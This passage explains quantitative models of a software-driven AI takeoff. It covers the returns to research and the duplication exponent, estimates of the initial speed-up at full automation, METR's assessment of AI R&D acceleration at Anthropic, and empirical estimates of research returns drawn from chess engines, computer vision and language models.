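Changing *p* can still have a large effect on timing. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, the singularity arrives after 11 months if *p* is 0.3, about 22 months if *p* is 0.15, and 5.6 months if *p* is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden treat values of *p* from 0.15 to 0.6 as plausible. In the toy model, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.3 without changing *r* would delay the singularity from 8 months to 24.

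A low *p* has the opposite effect when *r* is below 1, because it makes the slowdown gentler. Eth and Davidson consider a case with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If *p* were 0.3 instead of 1, each doubling would take only 9 percent longer than the last, and about seven doublings would fit into the same period instead of five. A lower *p* means more duplicated work as the workforce grows, but for a given *r* and first doubling time, it also means that ideas get harder to find more slowly.

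That last condition matters because *r* equals *p*/*β*. If *λ* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while *β* stays at 0.25, *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Each doubling then takes longer than the one before, instead of less time. So more duplicated work can prevent a singularity if nothing else changes.

Davidson and Houlden nevertheless choose *r* and *p* independently in their simulations. They argue that the best evidence is about *r*. If past growth shows that *r* is 2, then a higher guess for *p* requires a higher guess for *β* to fit that evidence. This is reasonable as long as the evidence about *r* is better than the evidence about *β*.

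The choice of *p* also explains much of the difference between Davidson and Houlden's central case and that of Chan and colleagues, who use a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Their model doesn't include compute, so *p* equals *λ*. The resulting *r* is 1.39, not far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but *m* is 0.39 instead of 0.05. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. With an *m* of 0.05, the same rise would take about 66 doublings, which would multiply software by roughly 10<sup>20</sup>.

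A *λ* of 1.40 is also hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, so each researcher becomes more productive as the workforce grows. Jones's model restricts *λ* to 1 or less. Because *r* is easier to estimate from steady past growth than *λ* and *β* are separately, the 76 percent figure is less certain than the conclusion that *r* is above 1.

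### Other meanings of *r*

Papers on software takeoffs use the letter *r* for different quantities. In Ord's paper, *r* is the exponent in the growth law d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>. Since d*S*/d*t* is proportional to *S*<sup>1 + *m*</sup>, his *r* equals 1 + *m*. He leaves out labour's share and writes *r* as 1 + *λ* − *β*.

The two versions of *r* are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. With *p* at 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's values of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 correspond to 1.175, 1.05 and 0.8 on Ord's scale. Putting their median of 1.2 directly into Ord's equation would give a doubling-time ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.97. With the same first doubling time, the singularity would then seem to arrive after about three months instead of 11.

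*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the condition for shrinking doubling times as a sum, *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1, where *φ* is 1 − *β* and *γ* is compute's share of research input. Substituting the median values gives 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, which matches the value on Ord's scale. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) subtracts 1 from this sum and calls the result *ε*, which is the same as *m*. It also gives the identity *ε* = *β*(*r* − 1), where *r* has Davidson and Houlden's meaning.

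*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the returns to making AI systems more efficient from the returns to making them more capable. In its model, growth keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, so efficiency returns of 2 wouldn't be enough if capability returns were 0.9. Even an accurate estimate of *r* could therefore be misleading if it were based only on efficiency.

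### Why constant doubling times are a knife-edge

Doubling times stay constant only if *r* is exactly 1, so that the growing workforce offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists call this a knife-edge because even a slight change in *r* leads to a different kind of growth. For example, if the first doubling takes 0.375 months and *p* is 0.3, an *r* of 1.01 produces a singularity after about 15 years, while an *r* of 0.99 never produces one.

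But the first 20 doublings take about seven and a half months in both cases. Even if a takeoff is very unlikely to be exactly exponential, exponential growth may still be a good approximation while software improves a millionfold.

People might also keep growth close to the knife-edge. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could add barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments could also deliberately aim for constant exponential growth to make AI capabilities increase more gradually.

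### How much depends on the power law

The knife-edge exists because the model uses powers of *S* with constant exponents. The same *m* then applies to every doubling, so even a small positive value guarantees a singularity. If *m* fell towards zero as software improved, doubling times could keep shrinking without adding up to a finite total.

Ord's growth law *A*·log(*A*) is an example. If *A* starts at 2, its growth rate rises in proportion to the number of times it has doubled from 1. Measured from one doubling to the next, *m* is about 0.14 when *A* is 2<sup>10</sup> and about 0.05 when *A* is 2<sup>29</sup>. A researcher who measured *m* at 2<sup>29</sup> would get the value implied by Davidson and Houlden's medians. That value leads to a singularity if it stays constant, but *A*·log(*A*) does not lead to one.

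Ord therefore thinks the knife-edge argument is weaker than it seems. If growth follows a power law and *r* could take any value, *r* is vanishingly unlikely to be exactly 1. But someone who is unsure of the growth law should also give some probability to laws under which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

Under the power law, diminishing returns alone never bring progress to a halt. Even in the case with an *r* of 0.6, software eventually grows as the fifth power of time, so it passes every finite level given enough time. As Ord notes, this result comes from the choice of formula, and more flexible equations can easily level off.

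Eth and Davidson defend the power law by arguing that researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, and that each idea improves software by some percentage. If a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in total effort should solve a similar number of them. Each doubling of total effort would then produce about the same number of software doublings.

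Other technologies also show similar patterns. In aircraft manufacturing and shipbuilding, costs tend to fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For transistors and solar panels, this pattern has lasted for decades and across several orders of magnitude. These cases are only indirect evidence, because workers and companies also learn from production itself, whereas the takeoff model concerns research. The economy as a whole is a closer comparison, since research effort and income per person have both grown roughly exponentially, with research effort growing faster.

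Such examples make a constant *r* plausible over the observed range. They give much less support for a constant *r* in a takeoff, where software might improve a millionfold within months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Eth and Davidson prefer the power law to the main alternatives, but they think an error in this assumption is one of the likelier ways their analysis could be overturned.

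## The starting doubling time

The first doubling time of a takeoff is the three-month baseline divided by the initial speed-up. The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progress is just after full automation than it was from 2020 to 2024. In Forethought's model, Davidson and Houlden treat speed-ups from 2 to 32 as plausible, with a median of 8.

| Initial speed-up | First doubling | First 20 doublings | All doublings |
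|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 45 days | 22 months | 44 months |
| 8 | about 11 days | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 32 | about 3 days | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |

The last two columns keep the returns to research, *r*, at 1.2 and the parallel-labour exponent, *p*, at 0.3, with no ceiling on software.

Both numbers in the division must refer to the same period. The speed-up of 8 compares full automation with a time when AI contributed little to research. Newer estimates suggest that software now doubles about every two months instead of three, but AI tools may have caused part of that change. If they did, dividing two months by 8, which gives a first doubling of about 8 days, would count some of AI's help twice.

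### Estimates of the initial speed-up

No company has fully automated its research, so every estimate of the initial speed-up relies on judgement or on a model. Most estimates use the definition of full automation given earlier, in which each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as the researcher.

When interviewers using this definition asked five AI researchers directly how much faster AI progress would become, the answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. These answers cover all AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent progress came from software and half from growing compute. If compute stops growing, software has to supply all of the progress, so it must improve 10 times as fast as before to make overall progress 5 times as fast. If compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve 9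 times as fast.

The same researchers also estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and experiments at smaller scales. Those answers had a geometric mean of 14, which becomes 28 for software. Asking about each source instead of the total nearly tripled the result. People may forget some sources when guessing a total, but they may also count overlapping gains twice when working through a list.

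Two other estimates come from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Automated researchers would greatly outnumber the people they replaced, so each would have much less compute for experiments. The team asked human AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute, and they expected it to be 40 percent slower. From this answer and a few assumptions, the team estimated that full automation would make software progress 21 times as fast.

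The team also considered specific ways to use abundant AI labour, such as running smaller experiments, choosing them better and wasting less compute. It estimated a speed-up of 5 times for a "superhuman coder", which matches top human engineers at coding but has weaker judgement about what research to do, and 417 times for a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher in every part of the job. Davidson and Houlden think their definition lies between these two systems, probably closer to the coder. The 80-fold gap suggests that research judgement matters a great deal, but a definition based on the number of AIs and their thinking speed barely specifies how good that judgement is.

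The last numerical estimate uses the economic model used for the takeoff itself, with labour's share of research input at 0.5 and the exponent for duplicated work at 0.6. Running 30 times as many researchers in parallel multiplies the pace of progress by 30<sup>0.5 × 0.6</sup>, or 2.8. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by a further 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't cause duplicated work. Together, the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast.

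This result is sensitive to labour's share. A share of 0.4 would give a speed-up of about 9, and a share of 0.6 would give about 26. The formula also implies that a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by 68 percent, whereas the researchers in the AI 2027 interviews guessed 40 percent.

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine a leading AI company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Someone who expects this to slow the company's progress enormously has some reason to expect a large gain from 30 times more researchers thinking 30 times faster. But the two effects need not be symmetrical, because chips would sit idle if there were too few researchers, and researchers would have to wait for chips if there were too many.

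### Why the median is 8

The four estimates that apply most directly to full automation are 10, 28, 21 and 15, with a geometric mean of about 17. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of about half that. They say they are being conservative because less capable AI systems may speed up research and make many of the easier discoveries before full automation.

In their model, each software doubling slows research by about 16 percent for a given input. If earlier AI systems had produced four more doublings than people would have by then, research would be half as fast, and the economic model's 15 would fall to about 8.

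Davidson and Houlden then spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, so they treat a speed-up between 2 and 4 as just as likely as one between 4 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 32. That wide range seems justified because, although the estimates agree to within a factor of three, they draw on the guesses of a few people, none of whom has seen a fully automated AI company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

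Partial automation offers more direct evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how much faster one leading company's models are improving. Donations fund METR's work, and it accepts access and free model use from AI companies but no payment, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani (2026).

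METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

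The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent models that Anthropic never released raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's technical report on an earlier model. METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access. With public models alone, a sceptic could still have argued that capability had jumped once without a lasting change in the trend.

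The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

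When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and METR is unsure how far it applies to more open-ended work.

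### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was causing most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the 80 percent figure tentative, and the figure rests partly on METR's judgement.

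Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

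Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would bear most directly on the software doubling time. Readers have to infer algorithmic progress from benchmark scores or rely on METR's judgement about data they can't see.

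Anthropic's own estimates were similar but more cautious. Its public document in August said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

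The factor of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. In contrast, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, as Mowshowitz points out.

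### From faster staff to faster software

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, models could be improving only twice as fast, because AI progress also depends on compute.

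Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall AI progress to double its pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Software must more than double its pace because AI capability also depends on training compute, which is assumed to keep growing at its old rate. If software supplied half of earlier progress, it must speed up 3 times, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough.

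If experiments and researchers matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the current gain in labour is about tenfold, close to the employees' reports, but says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

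A tenfold gain in this sense means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would help less. In Davidson and Houlden's model, it would make software progress 2 times as fast, while making researchers ten times as fast would make it 3.2 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the gain from faster researchers "serial labor acceleration" and says it was very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems were providing even a fourfold gain of this kind at the time.

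Other measures of productivity are harder to convert. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's May survey of AI use (2026), respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR had expected speed to rise more than value, and it gives tentative reasons to doubt that even the gains in value were that large.

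METR's benchmark results can give a rough software doubling time if we assume that half of earlier progress came from software, that compute still contributes at its old rate, and that the baseline doubling time is three months. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, software must then improve 2.8 times as fast, because half of 1 plus half of 2.8 is 1.9. The table applies the same conversion to METR's other estimates.

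| METR's analysis | Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software | Software doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.6 months |

On the main estimate, Anthropic's software already doubles faster than it would at full automation if full automation sped up progress by only 2 times, the lowest figure Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. This holds after removing the fifth of the acceleration that METR credits to other causes, which lowers the software speed-up from 2.8 to about 2.4 times. The comparison is imperfect because METR's earlier period began in March 2024, while Davidson and Houlden's baseline covers 2020 to 2024. Still, if the main estimate is roughly right, full automation should speed up software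 progress by more than 2 times. A speed-up as low as 2 times is more plausible on the estimate for all developers.

### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind's new head also credits recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, for the recovery of the lab's Gemini models, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab. The explanation doesn't include a rate of progress, so it can't be converted into a doubling time as METR's estimate can.

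### A gradual approach to full automation

These partial speed-ups make the jump at full automation smaller. In an example from Davidson and Houlden, full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast as the baseline, but earlier systems had already made it 10 times as fast. If the baseline doubling time is three months, it would fall to about nine days before the takeoff began, and full automation would then shorten it only to about three days.

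Faster progress before the takeoff also leaves fewer easy discoveries for later. Six months at three times the baseline pace would produce six software doublings instead of two. Under Davidson and Houlden's median values, those four extra doublings would halve the pace of later research for a given input. Software would also be closer to its effective limits, and the returns to further research would be lower. Davidson and Houlden therefore say their main simulation, which begins with the full speed-up, overestimates the size of the takeoff.

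Their "gradual boost" variant begins with today's AI instead. At the start, AI adds 10 percent to the usual pace of software progress. The boost then rises in a straight line for five years to a maximum that the simulation draws from the same range of 2 to 32. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to growing compute, which doubles 12 times over the five years, a 4,096-fold increase, and then stops growing.

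If *f* is the speed-up from AI during the present doubling and *f*′ is the speed-up during the next one, the variant calculates

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup> × *f*/*f*′.

The middle factor is the feedback from better software, as in the main model. The last factor shortens the next doubling whenever AI takes over more of the research. Once the boost reaches its maximum, *f*/*f*′ equals 1 and only the feedback still changes the doubling time.

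The variant changes two other inputs. Davidson and Houlden had lowered their estimate of *r* to allow for progress before full automation. The variant simulates that progress directly, so they remove the reduction and raise the median from 1.2 to 1.7. Because the simulation starts with less advanced software, they also add three orders of magnitude to the distance between software and its effective limits, raising the median from 11 to 14.

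With a maximum of 8, the boost would make software progress about 2.5 times as fast after one year, close to what METR's main estimate implies for Anthropic. But the schedule is fixed in advance, so better AI software in the simulation doesn't bring full automation any sooner. A real company could use more capable systems to automate the remaining work faster, and the boost would then grow faster than linearly.

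While AI's speed-up is rising, doubling times can shrink even if *r* is below 1. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.3, so that feedback alone would make each doubling take about 15 percent longer than the last. If the speed-up rises from 2 to 2.5 between one doubling and the next, the second takes 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92 times as long as the first. The acceleration at Anthropic could have this cause. If so, doubling times would start to lengthen once AI had no more human work to take over.

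## Evidence on whether doubling times would shrink

Once AI does all the research, doubling times shrink only if the returns to software research, *r*, are above 1. No company has reached that stage, so researchers estimate *r* from past software improvements made by people.

### Comparing two growth rates

The simplest method compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency over the same years. If the number of researchers in a field doubles four times in a decade, while the compute needed for a given result halves six times, *r* is 6/4, or 1.5.

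This shortcut works only when effort and efficiency have both been growing at steady exponential rates for some time. Suppose a hundred people start a new project and the team never grows. They will still improve the software, so dividing its efficiency growth by zero growth in effort gives an infinite *r*, whatever the true returns are. If a young project's team grows slowly, the estimate is finite but still too high.

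Most current estimates go back to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tested this shortcut against more careful methods. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain.

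They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The jumps matter because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Over the same period efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the shortcut would have given an *r* of 2.4, almost three times as high.

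For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Because they had so little data, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the data to narrow it. Their starting 90 percent interval for *r* ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

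The table gives their results. The simple ratios in the study imply the doubling times for author numbers. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

| Field | Years | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
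| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that field has some of the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time is inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

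Every row also depends on which authors are counted. Defining a new field narrowly usually gives faster growth in effort than defining it broadly, because the narrow field starts with so few people. Faster growth in effort means a lower *r*. Erdil and colleagues had only one observation per field, so they could not test which definition fits best, or whether Jones's equation fits at all.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best and the estimate of returns is slightly below 1. It concludes that a singularity driven by software alone is plausible but not strongly supported by the evidence. One reason is that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

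Software still looks unusually productive compared with the rest of the economy. For the United States as a whole, an earlier study found an *r* of about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data. They also could not rule out from these data that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

### Adjusting the estimate for a takeoff

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure of about 1.4, which they consider the best evidence available. It describes how people improved the training efficiency of image recognition while their compute was growing. In a takeoff, AI systems would improve general AI software on fixed compute, so they adjust the figure in five ways.

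| Adjustment | *r* afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | one average rate of progress and a count of authors |
| More capable AI | 2.8 | small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training | 4 | judgement |
| Less growth in compute for experiments | 3 | judgement |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | two measured rates of progress in image recognition |
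| Worse returns by the time of full automation | 1.2 | a measured trend and a guess about the limits of software |

Like the three-month baseline, the first adjustment counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings in the number of copies. Software measured in copies therefore doubles twice as often for the same research effort, and *r* doubles. If capability gains were worth less than assumed, the first doubling would take longer and later doubling times would be less likely to shrink.

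Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by 1.45 to account for post-training, because fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding also improve AI systems and can let them think faster. They chose a modest multiplier because these techniques may soon hit diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same. They give no measurement for it.

The next step adjusts *r* because compute would stop growing. In the past, growing compute let researchers run more experiments of any given size, which helped them make progress. But Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Since leading models have grown along with the supply of compute, the number of such experiments has not risen. They therefore reduce *r* only from 4 to 3.

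On a fixed stock of hardware, researchers would also run out of easy algorithms to find. In the past, each time they got much larger computers, they could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and the easiest of those had not yet been found. Davidson and Houlden estimate this effect by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI, using models of many sizes, estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times, gives 1.7. This adjustment is based on data, but the studies used different methods, so hardware growth may not explain the whole gap.

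The last adjustment assumes that returns get worse as software approaches its limits. If software is ten orders of magnitude from those limits and *r* falls linearly from 1.7 to zero, each order of magnitude of progress lowers *r* by 0.17. Pre-training efficiency has been rising tenfold about every two years, so Davidson and Houlden allow for three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers *r* to about 1.2.

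That deduction depends on how fast software improves before full automation. Epoch AI's best guess is now a tenfold improvement per year. At that rate, five years of progress would lower *r* by 0.85 instead of 0.5, leaving it below 1. Faster progress could also mean that *r* was higher to begin with, unless research effort also grew faster.

The final median is close enough to 1 that fairly small changes to the inputs would reverse the conclusion. The two doublings assumed for greater capability lie between estimates of 1.7 and 2.5. Using 1.7 throughout would give a final *r* of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. Starting from the chess estimate of 0.83 and keeping all the other steps the same would give an *r* of about 0.7.

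Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a third of the median to three times the median, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, about 58 percent of the range lies above 1, which gives their roughly 60 percent chance of accelerating progress. With the parallel-labour exponent at 0.3, each doubling takes 37 percent longer than the last at the low end of the range and 14 percent less time at the high end.

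### Counting only efficiency

The conversion from capability to copies is speculative, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* for improvements that only make AI systems cheaper to run. They again start from 1.4. Research on the best balance between model size and training data implies that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model by a factor of two to four. That could halve *r*, so they lower it to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because developers can also cut running costs in other ways, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, storing a model's numbers less precisely, or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

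They conclude that *r* is fairly likely to be above 1 even without capability gains. But this calculation leaves out the last three adjustments in the main estimate, which together cut *r* by about 70 percent and would turn a range of 1 to 2 into about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of these adjustments may matter less for running efficiency than for training efficiency, since a small experiment can show whether a model runs more efficiently. The efficiency-only range describes conditions closer to the past than to a takeoff, and it isn't an independent check on the figure of 1.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a newer estimate of efficiency returns, 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

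### Greenblatt and Davidson on duplicated work and smarter AI

Ryan Greenblatt made a separate estimate of *r*, and he and Tom Davidson compared their assumptions online before Davidson and Houlden published their estimate. They disagreed about *λ*, the exponent that allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. At the time, Davidson favoured about 0.4, but said there was very little evidence to determine the value. He believed that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the 2024 study, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

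Greenblatt found such low values implausible. With *λ* at 0.4, a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one working 16 times as fast, or four times as fast with *λ* at 0.2. He thought 0.4 was more believable for smaller changes in the number of researchers, where it means a thousand researchers match a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast. His own median was about 0.55. The later paper uses 0.6, closer to Greenblatt's figure than to Davidson's original one.

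Davidson argued that, taking past progress as given, a lower *λ* makes a takeoff slightly more likely to accelerate, even though it makes extra copies of an AI system less useful. Research effort grew mainly because companies hired more people. If those people duplicated a lot of work, effective effort grew less than headcount did, so the returns to each unit of effort must have been higher. AI systems would suffer less from duplication because some of their gains would come from thinking faster.

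Davidson's larger objection was that Greenblatt had mostly counted improvements that make AI systems cheaper or faster, rather than smarter. Davidson thought each doubling of algorithmic efficiency was worth about two doublings of parallel labour once greater capability was included. Greenblatt agreed that he had given too little weight to capability, and raised his probability to perhaps 60 percent that software alone could sustain acceleration.

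The two questions are connected, because when extra copies add less to research speed, it takes more of them to match a gain in intelligence. Suppose better judgement makes research 20 percent faster. Ignoring limits on compute, a company would need 36 percent more researchers to get the same gain if *λ* is 0.6, and 58 percent more if *λ* is 0.4.

Neither of them had a direct measurement of how much smarter AI systems speed up research. Greenblatt based his estimate on language models, which are more relevant than image recognition, but he guessed their rate of algorithmic progress from general impressions and a few open models. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond their arguments.

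### Why better data may require experiments

In 2025 Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, and Parker Whitfill updated the estimates and added language models. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include values below 1. Chan and colleagues still relied on these results in September 2026.

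Ho and Whitfill warn against relying on these numbers. Their count covers only papers on language models, so it leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network that became popular through work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would make the count too high, because most have nothing to do with language models.

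Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort inside one company, OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 130 percent a year and its staff at about 85 percent. They give compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total research input grew at about 115 percent a year. Training efficiency grew at about 110 percent, which makes *r* about 0.96. This count leaves out academics and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also used. Effort in universities probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

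These figures describe the returns when labour and compute grow together. In a takeoff only labour grows, and in the simplest model labour makes up one third of research input. That cuts the company estimate to about 0.3 and the estimates from papers to between 0.4 and 0.6, so every central value falls below 1. Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller cut because they think the number of useful experiments has hardly grown. If they are right, labour produced most of the past progress, and holding compute constant would reduce the returns only slightly.

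The measures of software progress are also crude. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that training efficiency improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of *r* leave out post-training, which would make them too low. They also note that most estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which would make them too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

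Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical work on the same records will add little, and they propose experiments:

- Researchers could test old and new algorithms on old and new training data, to find out how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an AI company might not be able to produce rapid gains through better algorithms alone.
- A company could randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. This would show how much progress depends on compute without the problem that the best-funded teams may also have the best researchers.
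- Researchers could train models of many sizes to see whether methods that work in small experiments also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with much less compute.

The comparison of transformers with older LSTM networks, described earlier, is an experiment of the third kind. The transformer's advantage grew with the training budget, which suggests that small experiments can understate the value of an idea. That points to lower returns on fixed hardware, though the comparison covers only one design change.

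Experiments at the scale of the leading models would cost as much as training those models, so only a few companies could run them. They would also not show whether Jones's equation still holds when research effort grows a thousandfold in a few years, or whether AI systems can do the whole job, including the parts that require learning from very few examples.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer work has updated the figures for algorithmic progress but has not settled the value of *r*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. It halved about every 9 months, close to the older estimate of 8 months.

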